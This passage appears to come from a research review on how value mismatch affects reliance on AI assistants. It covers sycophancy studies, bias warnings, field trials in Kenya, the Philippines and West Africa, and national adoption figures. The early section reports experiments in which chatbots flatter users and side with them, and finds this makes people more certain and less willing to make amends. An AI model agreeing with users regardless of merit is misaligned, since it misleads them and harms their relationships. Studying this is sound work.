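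Opinions are also narrower than values. Two people who care equally about animals can disagree about using them in medical research. The whole conversation was an argument about a contested topic, where a mismatch is most obvious, so we can't tell from the experiment whether someone who disagreed with GPT-5 about taxes would trust it less with a spreadsheet.

### Assistants that agree too readily

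Several experiments suggest that users would be worse off if developers made models agree with everyone, though this could raise satisfaction if people prefer assistants that share their opinions.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. When asked for personal advice, the models did so 48% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

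In the most realistic of the experiments, 800 Americans each spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o that either took their side or criticised them. Compared with people who got the critical version, those who got the agreeing version were more convinced that they had been right (by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale) and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

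Another 1,605 people imagined being the person Reddit readers had blamed in a conflict. Reading a reply that took their side reduced their willingness to make amends by 21% to 28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read a reply taking their side apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

The results of these comparisons depend partly on how the other assistant behaved. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the critical version of GPT-4o was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." The experiment therefore compares praise with condemnation, and some of the gap may come from people apologising more after a scolding than they would have without any advice. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because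 readers often took neutral replies as approval.

In the conversations about real conflicts, nobody established who was in the wrong, so a user who had done nothing to apologise for may have got better advice from the version that agreed with them. The imagined conflicts came with verdicts from Reddit, which mostly reflect American norms. Someone from a family where adult children always take in their ageing parents might reasonably reject a verdict about a mother-in-law who moved in.

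This makes sycophancy hard to distinguish from a good value match, since an assistant that defends such a user against Reddit's verdict could be flattering them or applying the user's own standards. A researcher could test this by having the mother-in-law tell the same story to the same assistant, with the same family values stated in the prompt. An assistant that sides with whoever is talking is being sycophantic, while one that reaches the same verdict both times is applying a standard, which may sometimes go against the user.

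*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives a simple example of the first pattern: ask a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter, and it is likely to agree either way. Agreement from such an assistant carries little information. If *a* is how often it agrees with users who are right, and *b* is how often it agrees with users who are wrong, then

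P(right, given agreement) = P(right) × a / [P(right) × a + P(wrong) × b]

Suppose you are 50% sure of something and an assistant agrees with you. If it agrees with 95% of users who are right and 85% of those who are wrong, its agreement should raise your confidence only to 53%. If a second assistant also agrees with 95% of users who are right but with just 20% of those who are wrong, its agreement should raise your confidence to 83%. The second assistant deserves more trust, even though it will disagree with you more often.

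People seem to have trouble noticing when a chatbot is biased in their favor. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked to chatbots, mostly about issues such as gun control and abortion. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them and considered them unbiased, but considered the ones that challenged them highly biased. Brief conversations with the agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with the disagreeing ones made them less extreme and less certain.

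The third experiment also tested what caused these effects by comparing chatbots that gave facts about the topic with chatbots that only validated or disagreed (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). One-sided facts contributed most to extreme attitudes, while validation contributed most to people's enjoyment of the conversation. An assistant that speaks warmly but still presents the evidence against users' views may therefore keep much of what people like about an agreeable assistant without misleading them.

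Trusting AI less doesn't necessarily protect people from its influence. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, all participants read AI-written replies, but some believed a person had written them. Those who knew the replies came from AI trusted them less, but the replies affected both groups' judgement about equally.

Most of these experiments last only minutes. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. They found that sycophantic AI changed how users approached their closest relationships. Assistants that people enjoy using may therefore have drawbacks that wouldn't show up in ratings taken right after a conversation.

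### Showing people an assistant's values

People may also rely on an assistant less because of what they have heard about its values, even if its answers stay the same. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, by Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, tested this with 73 people in India and 76 in the United States. Each participant wrote two short texts with suggestions from GPT-4o, on topics taken from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

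Some participants first saw a bar chart of GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important family, work and religion are. A second group filled in the same survey before seeing the chart, and a third saw the model's answers next to their own. The remaining participants saw no chart. On average, AI reliance (the share of the final text that came from suggestions) was 20.1% lower in the three groups that saw a chart. Most of this difference came from the group that saw the chart without taking the survey first, where reliance was 23.8%, compared with 36.4% among participants who saw no chart. In the other two groups, reliance was about 13% lower on average, which could be due to chance.

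Even the larger drop is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treats each person's texts as independent, as in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. If a person's two texts correlate at 0.5, the p-value rises to about 0.02, above the 0.0167 threshold that Gao and colleagues set to account for making several comparisons.

Another hypothesis, the one most relevant to value mismatch, was that people would rely on the AI less the more their values differed from the ones in the chart. The data supported it (regression coefficient −0.025, p < 0.001). The regression probably used unscaled value differences, in which case people whose values were one standard deviation further from the chart let the AI write roughly 8 percentage points less of their text. The paper describes the differences as running from 0 to 1, which would mean that somebody with completely opposite values relied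 on the AI only 2.5 percentage points less than somebody with identical ones, but the standard error is too small for that scale.

There are three reasons to doubt that the mismatch caused this. First, the regression didn't control for country, and across the experiment suggestions made up 44.0% of the Indians' texts but 17.7% of the Americans'. If the Americans' survey answers were also further from GPT-4o's, the difference between countries could produce the correlation even if nobody cared about the values in the chart. Second, showing people their own answers beside the model's should have made a mismatch most obvious, but it didn't reduce reliance more than the simpler chart did. Third, most of the suggestions participants saw were neutral on the values in the chart, so there was usually nothing to object to.

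The group whose reliance fell most also wrote more distinctive texts. About 60% of their texts included personal stories or specific reasons, compared with 39% in the group with no chart. One person described a mysterious elf who delivered new Christmas pyjamas. For a text about a favourite festival, relying less on AI looks like an improvement. Writing this way may have taken longer, but the paper doesn't report writing times.

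### Warnings about political bias

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a larger experiment on whether people are harder to persuade when they believe an assistant is biased against them. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that each job an immigrant takes means one less for a US citizen. Each person discussed one such view with GPT-4.1 over three rounds, and the model tried to talk them out of it without making anything up.

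Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. Others got a stronger warning that added facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him beside Donald Trump (for Democrats) or Nancy Pelosi (for Republicans). A third group read that AI systems can be biased in general, and a fourth got no warning. The model's instructions were the same for every group.

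| Warning | Drop in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Biased toward the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 28% figure runs from 16% to 40%. Of the people who got no warning, 34.4% abandoned the misconception completely, compared with 22.1% of those who got the stronger warning. The general warning made almost no difference, so people were reacting to a bias that favoured the other side, not simply to the idea that AI makes mistakes. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

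The 28% figure is probably too low, because everyone started out agreeing with the misconception and some would have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation. If that accounts for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, the model's influence without a warning was 1.00 point, and the stronger warning removed about 34% of it.

Participants who got the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, and there was little sign that they dismissed what the model told them. But they had agreed to complete a paid survey, whereas an ordinary user who distrusts ChatGPT can leave. Participants who got the stronger warning were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again (by 0.20 standard deviations).

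Whether these people were worse off depends partly on the topic. The effect of immigration on jobs is a question of fact, and someone who keeps a false belief about it because of a photograph is worse off. Another of the "misconceptions" was that the federal government *should* cut spending in hard times, as a household must. Economists can explain why the comparison fails, but a person may still want a smaller government for other reasons. The model also had instructions to choose its arguments, tone and style to be as persuasive as possible. Some resistance to that is sensible, especially when users don't know whose views the model is promoting.

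### Choosing an adviser and letting it act

People may accept an assistant's conclusion while rejecting its reasons, or the reverse. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied the two judgments separately. They gave 121 people in the United States and the United Kingdom a values questionnaire and then eight everyday dilemmas. In one, a user can go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for a work presentation.

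Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. For someone who ranked caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because being there shows that you care. Another also recommended the party, but because it would strengthen the person's reputation. The third recommended staying home, on the grounds that a lasting friendship doesn't require you to overextend yourself. Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision, and their choices divided as follows:

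| | Reasons from the value the person ranked higher | Reasons from the other value |
|---|---|---|
| Decision that the higher value favours | 31% | 29% |
| Opposite decision | 40% | Not offered |

The most popular adviser reasoned from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advisers to offer an alternative grounded in what they care about. If so, people don't always want agreement, which would be encouraging after the experiments on sycophancy.

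The design allows a simpler explanation, though. Participants may have ignored the advisers' reasons and chosen one who recommended what they already wanted to do. Two of the three advisers, who together got 60% of the choices, recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured, and the third recommended the opposite. If 40% of participants wanted the opposite decision, the third adviser would get 40% of the choices and the other two would get about 30% each, which is almost exactly what happened.

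Park and colleagues inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire, so it could easily have been wrong for some participants. Someone who generally ranks friendship above achievement might still want to stay home before an important presentation. There is also little sign that shared reasons mattered on their own. Between the two advisers who recommended the same decision, the one with matching reasons got only 2 percentage points more, which could easily be chance.

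Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile public comment, dividing a charitable donation or screening job applicants. This time they could also choose none of the advisers. They chose none in 12% of cases when they would only consult the adviser, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. The consulting and acting questions used the same six situations, so the rise from 12% to 38% is due to the adviser's role rather than the task. The drafting questions used different situations, so the 27% is harder to compare.

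A value match had no detectable benefit for tasks where the adviser would act. Participants willing to delegate divided their choices almost equally among the three advisers, though the sample was too small to rule out a preference of around 10 points. Many people refused to delegate even to an adviser that shared both their reasons and their apparent decisions. All these choices were hypothetical, and participants didn't see how the advisers would handle the new tasks.

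People with stronger priorities among their values turned down help more often. The third of participants with the weakest priorities refused an AI draft 16% of the time, compared with 41% for the third with the strongest. People with firm values might worry more about a mismatch, but they may also need less help when a friend asks for advice because they are clear about what matters to them.

### Deciding how much to rely on an assistant

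How much reliance is sensible depends on the stakes as well as the assistant. Suppose that an assistant's work is good with probability p. Good work saves you an amount G, and bad work costs you an amount L. Using it is worthwhile when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, or

p > L / (G + L)

Much of the reluctance to delegate that Park and colleagues found could be ordinary caution about mistakes, with no value mismatch involved. If a good draft saves a user ten minutes and a bad one wastes a minute of reading, the draft is worth requesting whenever it has more than a 9% chance of being good. If the assistant will send the message itself, to a sister the user has quarrelled with, and a bad message will take two hours to put right, the threshold rises to 92%. A user who thinks the assistant gets such messages right 80% of the time should therefore ask for the draft but not let the assistant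 send it.

A mismatch should reduce reliance only when it makes good work less likely or bad work more harmful. A Republican who stops using ChatGPT to fix spreadsheet formulas after reading about Altman's donations loses a useful tool for no good reason, because the mismatch does neither. But if a devout parent asks about a daughter's marriage and the assistant gives little weight to religion, its advice is less likely to suit them, and they are right to be more sceptical. Some evidence suggests that people don't distinguish between these cases. DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger warning was only about political bias, but it also slightly reduced people's general trust in chatbots to give reliable information (by 0.10 standard deviations).

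A fall in reliance can be good or bad depending on which advice people stop accepting:

| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning of a mismatch | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| After, if people become more discerning | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| After, if people reject everything more often | 55% | 35% | 20 points |

In this invented example, total reliance falls by the same amount in both cases if good and bad advice are equally common. In the first case, users mostly stop accepting bad advice, while in the second they stop accepting good and bad advice equally. An experiment can distinguish these outcomes only if the assistant is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the assistant always argued for the economists' view. Having it argue for a false claim in half of the conversations would show whether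 the warnings make people better at judging its advice or just harder to persuade.

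## Field experiments in firms, workplaces and schools

In 2023, several hundred Kenyan business owners got an AI adviser that gave them both good and bad suggestions, and they acted on them with their own money. Field experiments like this one follow people through weeks or months of ordinary work or schooling, so they measure usefulness more directly than a ten-minute writing task does. Several have taken place far from the country where the model was developed.

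### Business advice in Kenya

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small business owners through Facebook advertisements. The typical participant was 26, had a college degree and had been running a business for a year. The businesses included poultry farms, fast-food joints and internet cafés. A random half could message an assistant based on GPT-4 over WhatsApp as often as they liked. The other half got links to business training guides. Only one person mentioned the guides when describing what they had changed.

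The researchers spent months adapting the assistant for Kenya. They instructed it to avoid expensive or high-tech solutions and to reply in the language of the question with three to five practical suggestions. If an owner needed money, it would suggest relatives, friends or a *chama* (an informal savings group) instead of venture capital. The researchers also ruled out health, religion and politics, which removed many of the subjects on which the model's values and the owner's might have clashed.

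Otis and colleagues measured success with an index of revenue and profit from four surveys over about two months. The average effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16, so it could easily be zero. But owners whose businesses had performed above the median before the experiment did about 15% better with the assistant, while the rest did about 8% worse. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version that *Management Science* accepted, reports a loss of nearly 10% for the second group.

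The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain (p = 0.007 compared with p = 0.07). The evidence for a difference between the two groups is also fairly strong, because the researchers preregistered that comparison and it remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Why the weaker businesses lost money

Otis and colleagues found no sign that owners of weaker businesses asked worse questions. They sent about as many messages as owners of stronger businesses, on similar topics, and got similar advice. A program trained to guess from an owner's questions whether the business was strong or weak did no better than chance.

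The researchers attribute the result to the two groups acting on different suggestions. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, they write that every owner received some generic ideas, such as cutting prices, and some suited to their business. The stronger owners chose more of the suited ideas. One who ran an internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and another who owned a car wash began selling cold sodas to waiting customers. The weaker owners more often cut prices or bought advertising, which loses money unless it brings in enough new customers.

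The surveys support part of this. Among weaker owners without the assistant, 41% mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their businesses, and access to the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Access made no significant difference among the stronger owners.

However, the online appendix from Otis and colleagues also shows that 55% of the stronger owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising. The assistant therefore only made weaker owners mention them about as often as stronger owners who had no AI. Discounts may hurt a weak business more, or weak owners may choose the wrong things to discount, but counting mentions can't show either. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues gave a different explanation for the losses, which was that weaker owners asked for help with harder problems.

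Ill-fitting advice probably played a part, but it was a poor fit for the owner's business rather than for Kenyan values. Cutting the price of phone chargers, for example, doesn't conflict with anyone's principles. Strong and weak owners also lived in the same country and got similar advice, so foreign norms in that advice could explain the results only if they hurt just the weaker owners. That could happen if the weaker owners' values were further from the model's, but the researchers compared effects by past performance, gender and use of ChatGPT, not by values.

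Some of the assistant's suggestions may have reflected a lack of local knowledge. It recommended poultry farming 42 times and selling second-hand clothes 9 times, both common businesses in Kenya, but it also recommended email marketing 10 times and dropshipping (selling goods online that a supplier ships directly to the buyer) 8 times. The last two seem better suited to someone running an online business in the US than to a kiosk owner in Kenya.

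David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise to make good use of AI advice, and that human coaches may help those who lack it. Coaching would address a difference in skill but would not change the model's norms.

There were no American owners in the experiment, so it can't show whether a value mismatch reduced the benefit for Kenyans as a whole.

### Customer support from the Philippines

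Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents who answered technical questions for a large software company. The customers were small business owners in the United States, but 89% of the agents worked elsewhere, mainly in the Philippines. If a mismatch with American norms made AI much less useful, the agents in the Philippines should get little out of an assistant trained to please American customers.

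The assistant used a version of GPT-3 trained further on the company's own chats, with extra weight on those of its best agents. It suggested replies while agents chatted with customers. Agents could ignore the suggestions and on average followed only 38% of them.

The company gave agents access in stages, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, and managers chose who went first, so this was not a randomised trial. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's work after getting access with the change over the same months among agents without access. Managers might have favoured agents who were already improving, so the researchers repeated the analysis using the date when anyone on the agent's team first got access. The effects on speed were almost identical, and the effect on problems solved was larger.

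Access to the assistant let agents solve 15% more problems per hour, up from about two. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36%. The most skilled fifth didn't become significantly more productive, and they solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems. The suggestions may have distracted them or been easier to accept than to improve.

Even if the Americans gained far more than everyone else, the workers abroad must have benefited. Suppose that the 11% of agents in the United States became 40% more productive. For the average to be 15%, the remaining 89% must have gained

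(15 − 0.11 × 40) / 0.89 ≈ 12%

This assumes the productivity figures cover the same mix of countries as the whole sample, which may not be quite right because some subcontractors didn't record whether problems were solved.

The agents' English also became more fluent, especially outside the United States, and the weaker agents began to write more like the stronger ones. A similar convergence in Agarwal and colleagues' writing experiment removed details from Indians' descriptions of their own festivals, but for the support agents, writing more alike was part of doing the job well. Customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often. The agents may also have earned more, since managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay.

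This result is a limited counterexample to the idea that AI with American norms is of little use to people elsewhere, because the assistant was well matched to the customers and the employer, whom the agents had to satisfy. An agent in Manila might find "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" too chummy and still send it, because the reader is a shop owner in Ohio. The result fits Tan and colleagues' finding that a cultural match helped only on local tasks, which also suggested that the audience matters more than the user. Studying an assistant that advised the same agent on whether to send money to a cousin would be a much better test of whether a mismatch with the agent's own values matters.

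### Tutoring in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

American models have also reached schools far from their developers. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* describes an after-school English programme in Benin City, Nigeria. Secondary school students used Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, twice a week for six weeks in June and July 2024. The programme followed the Nigerian curriculum, and teachers supported the students.

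Students randomly assigned to the programme scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than students who weren't in it. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the whole test, but the test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which students would be expected to gain from six weeks of using a chatbot. The English result is more informative, though some of it may come from the extra lessons and the teachers rather than from Copilot.

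Google ran a preregistered randomised trial of Guided Learning, a tutoring mode in its Gemini assistant, with 1,763 students in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). After eight weeks, the students with Gemini scored 0.258 standard deviations higher in mathematics than the control group, according to The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026).

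Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That sounds enormous for eight weeks, but it implies that a typical year adds only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations:

0.258 / 1.7 ≈ 0.15 and 0.258 / 1.2 ≈ 0.22

The same improvement would equal fewer "years" in a country where students usually learn faster. Comparing countries in "years" would therefore make AI look most useful where students usually learn most slowly, even if students everywhere learned the same amount from it.

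The Context reports that the strongest students in Sierra Leone gained the most. The students were all learning the same subject in the same district, so this is another case where gains differed without any obvious difference in culture.

Both trials suggest that an American model can be a useful tutor in West Africa. But the lessons were on fractions and English grammar, which leave little room for conflict between a student's values and a model's. Results might differ for lessons on marriage, religion or national history, and neither trial compared the tutor with one that had different norms.

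### How a difference in skill can look like a difference in culture

An online experiment in Argentina helps show how much skill alone can do. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 for *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* The less educated group had never started a degree or had completed less than half of one, and the more educated group had completed more than half.

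Each person had to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food-delivery service or an appliance shop, working out the cause from a report and proposing a solution. A random half could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which already had the report. Another model graded the answers, and two economics students who marked a sample by hand gave similar grades.

Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With AI, the gap was only 0.139 and could have been due to chance. The assistant raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834. The groups' skills did not converge as much, because when everyone then answered questions without the assistant, the more educated people who had used it still scored 0.200 higher than the less educated people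 who had.

Now imagine two countries whose people have identical values and speak the same language. In country A, 80% of people are highly skilled, and in country B only 20% are. The table shows the average benefit in each country if skilled and unskilled people gained as much as the corresponding groups did in Argentina or in Kenya:

| | Country A | Country B | Gain gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
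| Email task, as in Argentina | +0.92 SD | +1.16 SD | −0.24 SD |
| Business advice, as in Kenya | +10% | −5% | +15 percentage points |

The countries differ only in skill. A reader might wrongly conclude from the second row alone that the model's values suited country A and harmed country B, or conclude the opposite from the first row alone.

Differences in skill can also be mistaken for cultural differences in how people use an assistant. In Cruces and colleagues' study, the less educated Argentines were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the AI's text into their answer unchanged, while the more educated ones gave the assistant more detailed guidance on how to think through the problem. If the first group had been Indian and the second American, readers might have concluded that Indians defer more to machines.

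The results from Argentina and Kenya were opposite probably because the tasks were so different. The Argentine email problem included all the necessary information, so even someone who copied the assistant's answer could do well. Kenyan owners received about two dozen suggestions each on average and had to decide which were good. Values are also more likely to matter in open-ended advice like this, so it is especially important to measure users' skill there before blaming a value mismatch.

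### Online shopping in many languages

A company that serves customers in more than 100 countries could in principle compare how useful AI is in each of them. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven randomised experiments from 2023 and 2024 on a large online retail platform that works in about 20 languages. Detailed sales data were available for five:

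| Use of AI | What the control group got | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | An automatic message that no help was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreting searches | Basic translation | +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Descriptions written by people, or none | +2.1% |
| Marketing messages | Standard messages written by people | +1.6% (not significant) |
| Titles for Google advertisements | The sellers' own titles | −4.5% (not significant) |

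The 16.3% figure is so high partly because it compares customers who had AI help with customers who had none. When the company used human agents alone as the baseline, a chatbot that could pass customers on to a human raised spending by 11.5%, with weaker statistical support (p < 0.1).

The search experiment covered customers who used Arabic, Japanese and Polish, and the product description experiment covered English, Spanish, French, Portuguese and Korean. But the main results combine the languages. Fang and colleagues break the results down by type of seller and product and by customers' shopping experience, and find that less experienced customers gained more. They don't break them down by language or country, so it is unclear whether Korean shoppers gained as much as French ones. Even separate figures would not isolate the effect of values, because the model might write better French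 than Korean.

The product descriptions come closest to a cultural mismatch. Most of the platform's own goods came from Chinese suppliers, who usually present products in images with a little Chinese text. That suits Chinese shoppers, but customers elsewhere are more used to written bullet points. The AI added these, which may have fixed a mismatch in conventions. But in the English part of the experiment, sales rose significantly (by 6.5%) only for products that had little or no description before, so customers there seem to have wanted information more than a familiar format.

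Another of the seven experiments tested AI translation between customers who didn't speak English and support agents in the Philippines. The company estimated that translation raised satisfaction by 5.2%. The agents were the same kind of people working under the same rules with or without translation, so better communication is a far more likely explanation than a closer match in values.

### A trial that would isolate values

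These field experiments compared people who had AI with people who didn't, and none randomised how well the AI's values matched its users'. They can show that a particular assistant was useful, but not whether different norms would have made it more useful. Tan and colleagues' study of supervisors and subordinates did compare domestic and foreign assistants in real jobs, but it didn't assign them at random.

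A question from the Kenyan experiment suggests how a better trial could work. A coffee vendor said too many customers owed money, and asked whether this was a sign of being too lenient and how to refuse credit politely. One assistant could put the business first and advise the vendor to stop serving anyone who hasn't paid. Another could treat generosity to neighbours as part of running a business well, and advise the vendor to keep serving regulars while collecting small repayments. Both answers are reasonable and require the same knowledge of Kenya.

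The two assistants would differ only in their written norms, as in the crossed design described earlier. They would share a model, a language and a file of local facts about prices, taxes, mobile payments and customs. Before the trial, both should do equally well on questions where values don't matter, such as how to record a sale. If one is worse at bookkeeping, the norms have changed its ability as well, and the instructions need revising.

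Before the trial, owners would fill in a values questionnaire, which the researchers would use to decide which assistant matched each person. They would then assign the assistants at random among owners with similar values, past profits and schooling, so that a difference in skill wouldn't be mistaken for a difference in values, as it could be with the two imaginary countries. Including a third assistant with the model's ordinary norms would let the researchers measure how much owners lose with the products they can already get.

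Profit can't be the only outcome measured, because it favours the assistant that puts the business first. A vendor who gives credit to neighbours on principle may earn less and still consider the advice excellent. Each owner should say in advance what they want from the business, such as income, time with family or a good name in the neighbourhood, and how much each matters. The researchers could then measure progress toward those goals alongside profit, and record refusals and how long owners kept using the assistant.

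The trial would have to be large. If 640 owners were split between the matching and mismatched assistants, and outcomes varied as much as they did in Kenya, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations. That is slightly smaller than the benefit the stronger Kenyan businesses got from having the assistant at all. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would take around 6,300 owners, plus more for the third assistant.

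## Adoption across countries, languages and subcultures

People in an experiment use the assistant the researchers give them, but elsewhere they can stop using one they dislike. If value mismatches put many people off, AI use should be lower in countries and communities whose values differ most from the models'. Checking this requires estimates of how many people use AI in each, and the available estimates are rough.

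### How to count AI users

Many Windows computers send Microsoft data about how people use them, including visits to sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, turned this data into estimates for 147 economies:

share of people using AI = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

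The first term covers only people with at least 90 minutes of recorded use in a month. It also leaves out everyone who has declined to share data, which in parts of Europe is most users. Where fewer people than average share data, Misra and colleagues mix the country's figure with the world average:

adjusted share = raw share × (a / A) + world average × (1 − a / A)

Here *a* is the country's rate of sharing data and *A* is the average rate. If people in a country share data half as often as average, and the raw share is 40% and the world average 20%, the estimate is 30%. People who guard their privacy may also have particular views about AI, so this step could hide some of the differences that a test of values is meant to detect.

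The adjustment for phones assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers the same way they split their other browsing. Data is limited for Russia and Iran, and partly for China. Eight East African countries, including Ethiopia, Tanzania and Somalia, share a single estimate despite their different languages and religions.

The formula also lowers the estimates for poor countries, where fewer people own computers. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft users in both a rich country and a poor one use AI, but the factor for computers is 1.0 in the rich country and 0.3 in the poor one. Before the adjustment for phones, the estimates would be 30% and 9%. Misra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between AI use and GDP per person, and some of that correlation reflects computer ownership. The share of Microsoft users who use AI, without the other factors, would be a better measure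 for testing whether values affect adoption.

Surveys can reach people whose computers send no data to Microsoft, but they depend on what people remember and how they understand the question. The Bank of Korea surveyed 16,342 employed people in August and September 2026 (Telecompaper, *AI adoption rises among South Korean workers but productivity gains are limited*, 2026), and 66.5% said they used generative AI (IANS, *AI usage spreads rapidly in S. Korea but productivity gains remain limited*, 2026).

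Microsoft estimated that only 40.6% of all South Koreans aged 15 to 64 used AI. The difference in who was counted can't fully explain why this is lower than the figure for workers. If roughly 70% of working-age South Koreans have jobs and 66.5% of those use AI, workers who use AI would alone make up about 47% of the working-age population.

The choice of method also affects comparisons between countries. The Bank of Korea compared its result with a figure from separate research, 43% of workers in the United States. South Korea leads by 23.5 points in that comparison and by 7.6 points in Microsoft's data.

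Use is also an imperfect sign of usefulness. The South Korean workers said AI cut the time they spent on tasks by 9.2%, but the bank found no clear link between the time people saved and how much more or better work they did.

### Does value distance predict national use?

In the first quarter of 2026, 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI, compared with 31.3% in the United States and 17.8% worldwide, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). In the second quarter, the share was 73.3% in the Emirates, 64.3% in Singapore and 18.8% worldwide (Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*). The United States rose to 33.0% and still ranked 21st, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

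A simple version of the mismatch hypothesis predicts that use falls as a country's values get further from those of the country where developers build the models. The United States is at a distance of zero from itself, yet 20 countries use AI more. Distance from the models' own survey answers does no better. On the map by Tao and colleagues, GPT-4o was very close to Finland and very far from Jordan. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) has figures for both countries in the second half of 2025. The table adds a few others, with the regions that researchers usually use to group countries on the World Values Survey map:

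| Country | Cultural region | Working-age people using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Protestant Europe | 46.4% |
| Qatar | African-Islamic | 38.3% |
| South Korea | Confucian | 30.7% |
| Germany | Protestant Europe | 28.6% |
| United States | English-speaking | 28.3% |
| Finland | Protestant Europe | 27.3% |
| Jordan | African-Islamic | 27.0% |

Finland and Jordan have almost the same share of people using AI, although Jordan is much poorer. Norway and Finland are close both geographically and on the cultural map, but a far larger share of Norwegians use AI. Value distance isn't the main factor in how many people in a country use AI.

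That doesn't rule out a smaller effect. The seven countries were picked from the top 30, so countries with little AI use are missing. Ghana's values, for example, are almost as far from GPT-4o's as Jordan's are, and average use in sub-Saharan Africa was below 13% in mid-2025. Finland's figure may also be too low if few Finns share their data. And a country's average values may differ from those of its AI users, since most residents of Qatar and the Emirates are foreigners and the Jordanians who use ChatGPT may be less traditional than their neighbours.

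A proper test would cover all the countries and compare those with similar incomes, internet access and languages. Income is especially important because people in rich countries use AI more and also tend to hold the self-expression values that models lean toward. Use would therefore be higher in countries whose values are closer to a model's, even if nobody cared about the model's values.

Access and skills already account for much of the gap between richer and poorer countries. Microsoft divides the world into a "Global North" and a "Global South" and gives the share of people in each who have internet access and basic digital skills. Dividing AI use by those shares gives a rough idea of how common it is among people who are in a position to use it:

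| AI users as a share of | Global North | Global South | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All working-age people | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.79 |
| People with internet access | 30.5% | 23.4% | 1.30 |
| People with basic digital skills | 39.2% | 32.0% | 1.23 |

The North's lead shrinks from 79% to 23%. The remaining 23% includes the effects of price, language, local knowledge and values, as well as any errors in the estimates.

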